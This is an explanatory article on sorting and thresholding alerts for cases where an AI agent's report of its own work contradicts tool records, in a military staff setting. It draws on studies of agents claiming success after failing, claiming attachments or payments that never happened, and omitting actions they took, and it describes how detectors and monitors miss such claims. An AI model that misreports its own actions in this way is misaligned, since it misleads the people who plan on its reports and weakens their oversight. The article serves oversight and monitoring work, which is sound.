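# Triage, severity ranking and threshold tuning for alerts that an AI agent's report contradicts the record

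## What is a discrepancy alert, and why do a command's alerts need sorting?

A discrepancy alert is a notice to a person that an AI agent's account of its own work does not match the records its tools kept. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that acts on instructions through other software, such as by filing a request, changing a setting or sending a message. It then reports what it has done. Military staffs have begun to use such agents, so far mostly for paperwork. The report can matter as much as the action because other people in the staff base their plans on it and, for example, won't order fuel if an agent reports that it already has.

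Some of these reports are wrong. Software can catch some of the wrong ones by comparing reports with logs, but it also flags many mismatches with innocent causes, and a command has a limited number of people to review them. Triage is the sorting of these mismatches. It includes threshold tuning, which sets how strong a mismatch must be to raise an alert, and severity ranking, which orders alerts by the harm at stake. The evidence on both comes largely from outside the military. Tests of civilian agents measure how often agents report falsely, and most of what is known about tuning comes from older alarm systems in aviation, banking, hospitals and network security.

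### One claim, from report to alert

In an invented example, an operations centre's agents make 2,000 claims a day: 1,200 about supply requests, 600 about network defence and 200 about orders they have relayed to units. A claim is an agent's statement that it did or did not take a particular action. At 06:40 a supply agent writes in its morning summary that it has requested 4,000 litres of diesel for delivery to the northern site by 18:00, and that the road should stay open all day.

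The reconciler, the software that compares claims with records and scores each mismatch, first has to find the claim in the prose. The remark about the road is a forecast, so the reconciler drops it. From the rest it extracts an action, an item, a quantity, a destination and a deadline. This step can require interpretation. If the agent had written that both sites were "sorted for fuel", the reconciler would have had to split that phrase into two claims, and an error there produces a mismatch even when the report is true.

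Next the reconciler looks for a record, meaning evidence of the action produced by the tool or system that carried it out. The agent's own notes do not count, because they only repeat its claim. The best kind of record is a receipt, a signed record of a single tool call that the agent cannot forge. In this case the supply system has a log entry from 06:38 for 400 litres of diesel to the northern site.

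The reconciler then scores the mismatch, say from 0 to 1, with a higher number meaning stronger evidence that the claim is false. The item, destination and deadline all agree, and the log entry is two minutes older than the summary, so the two almost certainly concern the same request. The quantity is off by a factor of ten, and the reconciler gives the mismatch 0.8. The centre has set its threshold, the score above which a mismatch becomes an alert, at 0.6. The watch officer therefore sees the claim and the log entry side by side, rings the site and corrects the request before the depot loads the truck. With a threshold of 0.9, the mismatch would have stayed in a file, and the site would have learned of the error at 18:00.

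A score of this kind measures how likely the claim is to be false, but not the consequences of believing it. A request for printer paper and an order to cease fire can both score 0.8. A command therefore also needs severity tiers, which group claims by the harm done if a false one is accepted as true.

### Kinds of mismatch

The fuel request is one of five kinds of mismatch that a reconciler can meet.

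| Kind of mismatch | The agent's claim | The record |
|---|---|---|
| No record of the claimed action | It relayed the order to hold at the bridge to B Company. | The messaging system has no such message. |
| A record that the action failed | It blocked a hostile address at the firewall. | The firewall log has the command, then an error for lack of permission. |
| Wrong quantity, place or time | It requested 4,000 litres of diesel. | The supply system has a request for 400 litres. |
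| An action done but not reported | It added one firewall rule and made no other changes. | The log has the new rule and the deletion of an old one. |
| A late or missing record | It requested medical supplies for a forward post. | The link is down, and the log entry arrives 50 minutes later. |

A logged failure is the easiest of these to judge, because there is a log entry to check. But an agent may fail at 09:02 and succeed on a retry at 09:03, and a reconciler that stops at the first entry will raise an alert about a true claim.

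Alerts about missing records are harder to sort. For both the order that never reached B Company and the delayed request for medical supplies, the reconciler finds a claim with no record. The claim about the order is a misreport, a false claim about what was done, whatever the cause. The medical request is a benign mismatch, a mismatch with a true claim behind it. Waiting will separate them, since a late entry eventually turns up, but by then B Company may have crossed the bridge. A command could instead write a suppression rule, which stops a whole class of mismatches from raising alerts, and apply it to every site with a poor link. That would spare the watch officer many needless alerts, but it would also hide every order that an agent failed to send over those links.

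Finding unreported actions requires searching in the other direction, from the log to the report. Agents open many files and run many queries that no officer would want reported, so somebody first has to list the actions that a report must include. An omission is not always a misreport. The firewall agent's report was false because it ruled out other changes. If it had only left out the deletion, the deletion would still deserve an officer's attention, but the report would contain no false claim.

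### A day's alerts, counted

Suppose that 20 of the centre's 2,000 daily claims are misreports, a base rate of 1%. This rate is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic; the measured rates come from tests of civilian agents. Suppose also that at the present threshold the reconciler raises 100 alerts, 16 for real misreports and 84 for true claims.

Precision is the share of alerts that are real misreports, here 16 out of 100, or 16%. Recall is the share of real misreports that raise an alert, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The other four misreports scored below the threshold, so nobody sees them. Both numbers are needed to describe a reconciler, because one that raised a single correct alert a day would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

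If an officer needs ten minutes to examine an alert properly, 100 alerts take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, and 14 of those hours are spent on true claims. Two officers working eight-hour shifts and doing nothing else would not quite finish. Their review capacity, the number of alerts they can examine properly in a given time, is 96 a day. When tempo, the pace of operations, rises, claims arrive faster and others act on them sooner, so the same two officers face more alerts and have less time to catch a false claim before it does damage. If the command sets no order of priority, they will presumably work through the alerts in the order they arrive, and the alert about the message that never reached B Company will wait behind thirty queries about fuel.

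### The agents and the overseers

The American military already has AI agents. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reported a senior official's count from September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. The total was probably already out of date, because Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had given the same figure in early July, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher one within a day of Harper's article.

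Users of the platform can also build their own agents without writing code. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), they built more than 103,000 in under five weeks and by mid-April were running about 180,000 sessions a week. A session is one use of one agent by one person. If each session ended in a single claim, that would be nearly 26,000 claims a day, thirteen times the load of the invented centre. The number of agents has very likely grown since. An undated page sponsored by Google, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, puts it above half a million, though Google supplies the tool and has reason to quote a large number.

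The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, which announced the tool for building these agents, gives after-action reports, memos and financial analysis as example uses. An official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require, and that a human is expected to review each draft before submitting it. The agents were cleared only for unclassified tasks. Most do not yet order fuel or change firewalls, so the invented centre is somewhat ahead of what officials have described on GenAI.mil, but the department is moving in that direction. Officials told Harper that the most advanced commercial models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks, and Edwards describes a separate Pentagon project, Agent Network, launched to speed up battle management and targeting.

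AI agents are attractive because they write reports quickly, but that speed makes the reports hard to check. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference in November 2026 that a Spot Report Agent had cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, as MeriTalk reported. (A spot report is a brief message about something that has just happened.) At that rate one person could produce 40 reports an hour instead of three, while an officer who needs ten minutes to check each report could check only six. The figure is the builder's own and does not come from a combat command. Hetrick's team built the agent for the White House task force on the football World Cup, where soldiers worked alongside the FBI and the Coast Guard. The same team's work with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

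Oversight has not grown nearly as fast. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on October 14, 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April, and that officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage.

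The GAO also questioned officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Responsible AI Division handles guidance and education and does not staff watch floors, so its staff shortage is only indirect evidence that a command would be short of reviewers. The shortage does suggest that few people at headquarters could advise a command on setting a threshold.

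Neither the officials in these accounts nor the coverage of the GAO's findings gives alert figures for a reconciler in an armed force, so the counts for the operations centre are invented.

### False reports that the log would confirm

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Officials called off the operation when they determined that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The account rests on four anonymous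 sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026), and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

A reconciler would not catch another false report like this one. Hindustan Times reports that the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence to reach its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format and sent them out. Even a perfect log of every tool in that chain would have contained only a query, some retrieved documents, a formatted report and a transmission, all of which took place. The false claim was about the cargo, and a record of the software's actions contains no evidence of what the ship was carrying.

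A reconciler could have helped only if the report had also made a false claim about the chatbot's own work, such as saying it had checked the manifest against a port's register when it hadn't. None of the published accounts mentions such a claim. A single sentence often makes claims about both the agent's work and the world. When an agent writes that it "confirmed the convoy's arrival", the messaging system's records can show whether it called the convoy, but somebody at the gate has to check whether the trucks are there.

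## How often do agents misreport, and how well does software catch it?

In tests of civilian agents, false reports are usually much more common than the 1% assumed for the invented centre, but these rates are per run rather than per claim. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the closing message, and can contain one claim or dozens.

These tests mostly measure false success, in which the agent reports that it finished the task but the state of the system shows that it didn't. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the same failure as a final report that overstates what the agent did, and does not treat the mismatch as evidence of an intent to deceive. Under that definition, an agent that could not open a file and rebuilt its contents from a web search has misreported if it lets the user think it read the file, but not if it tells the user what it did.

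### How often agents report success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 runs of tau2-bench from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark simulates a customer-service desk where agents change flights, process returns and troubleshoot devices. After each run, software compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. This check counted 8,146 runs as successes and 1,730 as failures.

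Advani then sorted the failures by their closing messages, using two lists of text patterns. One list contains phrases that assert completion, such as "successfully" or "has been". The other contains admissions, such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its message matched only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases that matched both lists or neither.

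False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 48% in retail and 3% (15 cases) in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, and Advani suggests that this may suppress false reports. This is only a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data and differs from the others in other ways. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking.

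All these percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all claims. The 616 false successes are 6.2% of all 9,876 runs. If the invented centre's claims were false at that rate, it would have about 125 misreports a day instead of 20.

The text patterns do not test each statement against the log. Suppose an agent cancels a booking that company policy protected, and tells the customer that the booking "has been cancelled". The run counts as a false success because it failed and the message matches the first list. A reconciler, however, would find the cancellation in the log. Such cases are probably uncommon. Human annotation confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels checked against the full runs, although the task was to classify the closing behaviour, not to trace every action.

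Agents in AppWorld, the study's other benchmark, operate simulated shopping, payment, music and email accounts. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so no one has to interpret prose to know what they claimed. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. The agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had an explicit status. The two designs wrote "success" about 2,014 times in all, so roughly 71% of their success claims were false. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

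Newer models still misreport. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent agents that controlled robot arms in tasks such as finding a fake coin with a balance. Software scored each attempt from the logged motion and withheld the score from the agent. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9% of its own. Judging a physical scene from camera images is harder than reading a reply from a supply system, so the rates may well be lower in staff work.

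Agents also fail to report tasks they have completed. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), another test of agents in simulated physical tasks, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept navigating. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report reaching the goal only four times. Such episodes give a reconciler a record with no matching claim.

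### Scoring the text of a report

A common way to check an agent's work automatically is to have a second language model read the run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench, each with five prompts, and compared them with much simpler classifiers.

The comparison uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots recall against the share of true claims wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

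The best result from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani hid the agent's closing message from it. Supplying the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help. Three of the judges rated runs with assertive closing messages as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever had happened in the database. These were not the strongest models of late 2026, so a newer judge might do better.

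The classifiers count words and pairs of words in a run and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. They reached about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. On AppWorld, where the classifier reads the sequence of tool calls instead of prose, Advani reports 0.95. That result is less useful because all 1,879 runs in the test had failed. The classifier was separating false successes from failures the agent had already admitted, which a reconciler doesn't need to catch.

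Classifiers perform worse on subjects they weren't trained on. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored about 0.69, because much of what it had learned was the vocabulary of one business. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the simplest version back to 0.83 but lowered a more complex version from 0.66 to 0.54. A command that wanted such a detector for fuel requests would first have to find and confirm dozens of its own false fuel reports.

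Advani also measured what a reviewer would gain by reading only the most suspicious 5, 10 or 20% of tau2-bench runs. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Runs flagged | Classifier recall | Classifier precision | Judge recall | Judge precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% (43–59) | 72% (57–86) | 6% (3–10) | 56% (22–89) |
| 10% | 72% (63–80) | 50% (40–60) | 13% (8–17) | 58% (32–79) |
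| 20% | 89% (82–95) | 31% (24–38) | 25% (18–31) | 55% (39–71) |

The classifier's results are encouraging. A reviewer who reads one run in ten finds nearly three quarters of the false successes, and half of the runs they read are false successes. But the test contained only false and true successes. In a live system, the classifier would also have to score honest failures and ambiguous messages.

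The judge's columns need more careful reading, because the two methods were evidently tested on different mixes of runs. The classifier's figures imply that about 7% of its runs were false successes, while the judge's imply about 45%. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of all runs can catch at most 22% of them, however good the judge is. On a 7% mix, the judge's middle setting would flag about 8% of runs and still catch 13% of the false successes, but its precision would be near 11%, since precision falls with the base rate. The classifier is therefore still ahead, but Advani's figure of four to eight times as many false successes caught for the same reviewing effort comes from comparing results on different mixes.

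The text classifier did much worse in a later test. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one on Advani's pattern and applied it to agents running command-line tasks, holding out each task in turn. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 6 of 34 false successes.

### Checking a claim against a receipt

The alternative is to compare a report with what the tools recorded, regardless of how the report sounds. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that does this. The language model requests each tool call, and the surrounding software runs it and writes a receipt.

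The receipt holds an identifier, the tool's name, the time and duration, and separate hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The receipt also holds the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as the sender and subject of an email. The software signs it with a secret key that the model never sees, which prevents forgery. However, the published signing formula covers the identifier, tool name, hashes and time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts. Anyone able to edit stored receipts could change those two fields without detection unless the checker recomputed them from the original output.

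Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice. The software runs the search, finds three emails and writes a receipt. It then passes the results and the receipt's identifier to the model. It tells the model to cite the receipt behind each claim in its answer and to label the claim as a direct report of tool output, an inference, a statement from an outside source, a finding that nothing exists, or a claim without evidence.

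The checker treats each label differently. For a direct report, it looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claimed number and facts with the receipt, so "five emails from Alice" fails if the receipt shows a different number. For an inference such as "Alice seems worried", it checks only that the emails behind it exist. A claim that nothing turned up requires a receipt with zero results, and a claim about a web page requires a receipt for fetching that page. Claims without evidence go to the user marked as such. If the model skips the labels, which happened in 8 to 15% of answers depending on the model, the system treats the whole answer as unsupported, though it can still catch an invented receipt or a wrong count.

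Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages. Two thirds contained an inserted error, with 200 cases of each type.

| Type of error | What Basu inserted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | A reference to a call that never ran | 94.2% |
| False absence | "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | A changed name, price or similar detail | 89.1% |
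| Wrong count | Five results reported instead of three | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | A guess worded as tool output | 82.3% |
| Invented source | A web address the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average 87%. Since the types are equally common, the overall rate should equal that average, so the lower number looks safer. The false alarm rate on the 600 clean answers was 4%. If the same rate held for single claims, the invented centre's 1,980 true claims a day would produce about 79 needless alerts.

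Because Basu inserted the errors, the rates may not carry over to errors that agents make on their own. When an inserted error claims a call that never ran, it cites an identifier that does not exist, so a lookup exposes it. An agent making its own error might instead cite a real receipt for a different call, or describe the action vaguely and cite nothing.

Errors of this kind also occur naturally. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tested agents on 12 kinds of office and customer-service work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes several claims from these tests with no matching action. One agent wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, but its email call contained no attachment. Another clicked a payment button and reported seeing a payment confirmation, while the browser still showed the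 payment form. It then added two flights to the user's calendar, although it had never confirmed the booking.

A language-model judge caught the missing attachment. In the institutes' tests, the judge received the tool calls and a list of narrow yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with human reviewers on 95.6% of the questions in one institute's runs and 99.3% in the other's. These figures cover every question, including the many easy ones, so they don't measure how often the judge detects false claims. Still, they contrast sharply with Advani's results. Bai and colleagues found something similar with robots. A fresh judge that saw the final camera frames caught 70.2% of one agent's false claims and 80.9% of the other's. A judge seems to do better with a specific question and evidence from outside the agent's account than with a whole conversation and a general question about success.

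### Where benign mismatches come from

The false alarm rate was 4% in a clean simulation, but it would probably be higher in a working network, where the record can be late, incomplete or hard to interpret.

A timeout can lead to a false alert or a real misreport. Suppose a supply system receives a request for 4,000 litres of fuel, commits the order and sends a confirmation, but the link drops the confirmation. The agent's log contains only a timeout. If the agent looks up the order and truthfully reports that it exists, a reconciler that reads only the agent's log will raise an alert about a true claim. If the agent instead assumes the request failed and sends it again, the depot will have two orders, and a report of a single order will be a misreport.

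*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) used a simulator to measure how often agents repeat an action. An atomic action either happens completely or visibly fails, and the simulator broke that rule in four ways: a timeout after the request was sent, a delay before a change became visible, partial success, and a conflict with someone else's change. At the highest fault setting, with timeouts on 35% of calls, agents that simply retried repeated an action in 72% of runs on a customer-activation task and 76% on an invoice task. When the software checked the state of the system before retrying, both figures fell to 20%. Each condition had only 25 runs, and the fault rates were chosen for the experiment.

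A stale read can make a record seem to be missing, just as a late log can. Many databases keep several copies of their data and update them one after another, so a query sent just after a change can return the old state. For example, a reconciler may find no record of an order that exists. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues let their checker return "unknown" as well as true or false, and an "unknown" result is a reason to wait and check again. A command could handle missing records the same way when a delay is acceptable. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that software that blocks an action whenever its underlying data has changed will block some harmless actions. A reconciler that treated every changed field as a contradiction would likewise flag harmless changes.

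When an action only partly succeeds, a check can flag a true report or pass a false one. If a batch of six requests ends with an error after four have gone through, the log may mark the whole batch as failed, and an agent that truthfully reports the four will contradict it. If the agent instead reports all six, a loose check may pass the false report. In the fuel example, a check that only looked for a diesel request would have accepted the 400-litre order, so somebody has to write out the full conditions for each kind of action.

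Software can misjudge a loosely worded claim even when the record is perfect. One method that Basu compared with receipts measured how closely each claim resembled the tool's output. It raised false alarms on 18% of clean answers, often because a correct paraphrase did not look similar enough. Structured fields reduce the problem but do not remove it. The receipt checker sometimes misread quantities in Chinese answers, which group large numbers by ten thousand. The same difficulty arises in English when an agent writes "two pallets of water" and the log has 96 cases.

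### What each kind of detector misses

A text classifier needs no log, so it can score reports about tools that keep poor records or none. But it scores the whole run, so the officer still has to find the false sentence. It will tend to miss a false report that reads like a true one, particularly about an unfamiliar kind of work. Advani recommends using such classifiers to decide what people should read first, and comparing reports directly with the state of the system where the stakes are high.

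Record checking can identify the exact claim and the entry that contradicts it, but it inherits every error in the record. Yang and colleagues, whose Receipt software shows an agent what a running program is waiting for and is unrelated to signed receipts, found one source of such errors. Some commands stop to ask a question, such as whether to delete a file. When an agent runs one with its input closed, nobody can answer, and the command may skip the action and still return status 0, the code for success. This happened with 18 of 156 tested commands (11.5%). The researchers had chosen commands that ask questions, so the rate for ordinary commands is presumably far lower. If an agent reported that one of those 18 commands had completed the skipped action, the report would be wrong, and a reconciler that relied on the status code would not flag it.

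For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran a monitor that learns rules about normal results from past runs and issues a notice when a result breaks one. It issued notices about as often in runs that ended in false success (8 of 34, or 24%) as in runs of the harmless versions of the tasks (57 of 225, or 25%). When the software told the agents that the command was waiting for an answer, false successes across five older models fell from 34 to 9.

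Record checking also misses claims that have no matching field in the record. A summary can quote every number correctly and still mislead, and a valid receipt for a query doesn't prove that the database was right. Record checking also can't check claims about the outside world, like the one about the Chinese ship.

Checking the end state, such as whether the files are gone or the order exists, closes some of these gaps. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) gave three models tasks in which the tool's reply misstated the outcome, and compared runs with and without access to an end-state check. Access reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points overall. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid the errors being tested. In a separate test where only part of the action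 had gone through, access reduced incorrect claims by 51.9 points. Wang injected the faults deliberately, so these results don't show how often tool replies are misleading in practice.

An end-state check cannot show who produced the state. If a clerk ordered the diesel and the agent claimed to have placed the order, the depot's books would still show 4,000 litres for the northern site. Only checking for a receipt for the agent's call would expose the false claim.

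## What is gained and lost when the alert threshold moves?

A classifier, a judge and a receipt checker can each give a claim a score, and a command then needs a threshold for that score. Lowering the threshold catches more misreports but also raises more alerts about true claims. The number of these extra alerts depends on the detector and, often more, on how rare misreports are.

### Why rare misreports produce mostly false alerts

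Three quantities determine precision: the base rate b, the recall R, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of true claims that raise an alert. Out of N claims, bN are misreports, and RbN of those raise alerts. The other (1 − b)N claims are true, and F(1 − b)N of them raise alerts as well. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts cancels N:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Suppose the invented centre runs its 2,000 daily claims through a text classifier as good as Advani's at its middle setting, which flags 10% of claims with 72% recall and 50% precision. If 7% of the claims are false, about the share in Advani's test, the centre has 140 misreports and 1,860 true claims a day. The classifier raises 200 alerts, about 101 for misreports and 99 for true claims, so F is 99 out of 1,860, or 5.3%.

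If the agents become ten times more reliable, so that only 0.7% of their claims are false, the same classifier still catches 72% of misreports, which is now 10 of 14. It also still flags 5.3% of the 1,986 true claims, which adds 106 needless alerts. The officers have fewer alerts to open, but only 10 of the 116 are about false claims. Precision has fallen from 50% to 9% although the classifier is no worse.

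The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to alarms about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

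In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that never misses could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. The inputs were not measured, but the conclusion that false alarms are the limiting factor holds for any rare event. At the invented centre's original base rate of 1%, 16 of 100 alerts were real. Perfect recall would raise precision to only 19% (20 of 104), while halving the needless alerts would raise it to 28% (16 of 58).

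The low rate of false claims also makes the unflagged claims look safer than they are. In the 0.7% case, 1,884 claims raise no alert and four of them are false, so 99.8% are true. But 99.3% of all claims would be true without the classifier, and the four it misses are more than a quarter of the day's misreports.

Recent tests show how far precision can fall when real faults are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied software that reads an agent's tool calls to detect whether an outsider's planted instructions have taken it over. Hijacking is a different fault from misreporting, but it is also likely to be rare. In the eleven evaluations the paper audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. At an attack rate of 2%, even one of the paper's own detectors with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise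 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with 12 false alerts for each real one. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of software that checks citations, about 24 of every 25 entries GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms at a base rate of 2%.

Precision also depends on the mix of innocent cases. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions but 39% of a harder set that resembled attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 12% if all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 4% if all were hard. A reconciler's precision would probably fall in the same way on a day when a bad link delays many logs.

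### What the two curves show

The ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, cannot show this fall in precision. It plots the share of misreports that are flagged against the share of true claims that are flagged. Neither share changes just because misreports become rarer, so the curve stays the same, as Williams (2020) explains in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*. A precision-recall curve drops when misreports become rarer, because precision depends on the number of flagged claims from both groups.

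The table below applies the three settings from Advani's test to the centre's 2,000 claims. The false alarm rates follow from Advani's recall and flagging rates.

| Setting | Recall | False alarm rate | Real alerts if 7% of claims are false | Real alerts if 0.7% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 51% | 1.5% | 71 of 100 | 7 of 38 |
| Middle | 72% | 5.3% | 101 of 200 | 10 of 116 |
| Lenient | 89% | 14.8% | 125 of 400 | 12 of 306 |

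Moving from the strict to the middle setting raises recall by 21 points and the false alarm rate by less than 4 points. This looks good on a ROC plot, and it is good when 7% of claims are false, since each extra misreport caught brings between two and three needless alerts. When 0.7% of claims are false, each brings about 26. Moving from the middle to the lenient setting brings about 7 needless alerts per extra catch at the 7% rate and 79 at the 0.7% rate.

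A command can work this out even if the test set's base rate differs from the one in service. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends measuring recall and the false alarm rate on a test set large enough to estimate both, then calculating precision for each base rate of interest. The method assumes that the misreports and true claims in the test resemble those in service.

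Some researchers go further and rank detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) whenever the event is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that correcting an error among high-scored cases raises AUPRC more than correcting one among low-scored cases, whereas AUROC rises equally for both. When misses do serious harm, the low-scored errors matter most, because a threshold cuts off real cases with low scores. AUPRC can also favour groups in which the event is more common. If supply agents misreport more often than agents that relay orders, a command that uses AUPRC to choose its reconciler may end up with one that is better on supply reports. The precision-recall curve is therefore useful for counting needless alerts at a given recall, but the area under it is a poor basis for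 choosing a reconciler when the rare misreports are the serious ones.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Neither curve shows where the threshold should go, because neither includes the cost of each error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold from those costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, given its mismatch. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless alert (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed misreport (a false negative). An alert is needless if the claim is true, so raising one has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Raising none has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when

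p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the threshold

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless alert, t* is 1/11, or 9.1%. An officer should then look at a claim even when it is 90% likely to be true. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, t* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

This short form sets the cost of correct decisions at zero, although an officer spends ten minutes reviewing a real alert, just as with a false one. The simplest correction is to set C_FN to the harm from the miss minus the cost of the review that would have prevented it. This correction makes little difference when the harm is large.

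In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested the formula on a standard network traffic dataset with a cost ratio of 10 to 1. A simple classifier with a threshold of 0.5 missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. After they calibrated its scores and lowered the threshold to 9.1%, it missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms. The change caught nearly three extra attacks for each extra false alarm, whereas the 0.7% example added 26 needless alerts for each extra catch. But the dataset contained tens of thousands of attacks, so the base-rate problem hardly arose. The test was also a simulation in which no analyst had to read the extra alerts.

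The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that the score is a true probability. The second is that the command has values for the harm from a missed false claim and from a needless alert, or at least their ratio, which requires a judgement about the harm each false claim could do. The third is that there are enough reviewers to check every alert the formula produces. If there aren't, a needless alert does more harm than wasting ten minutes, because it also delays the real alerts behind it in the queue.

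### When a score is not a probability

A detector is calibrated if about 30% of the claims it scores at 0.3 turn out to be false, and likewise for other scores. A detector can rank claims well without being calibrated. For example, halving every calibrated score keeps the claims in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the scores are no longer correct probabilities and the cost-based threshold is in the wrong place. Officers get many needless alerts when scores are too high and miss misreports when scores are too low.

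The error often comes from training. Misreports are rare, so developers often duplicate the examples of them or give those examples extra weight until misreports count as much as accurate reports. The detector then scores claims as though half of them were false. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one way of rebalancing data, describes research in which such methods led to strongly overestimated probabilities for the rare class without improving the AUROC. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported a measure of calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) raises the same concern about clinical models, whose scores doctors may read as a patient's actual risk.

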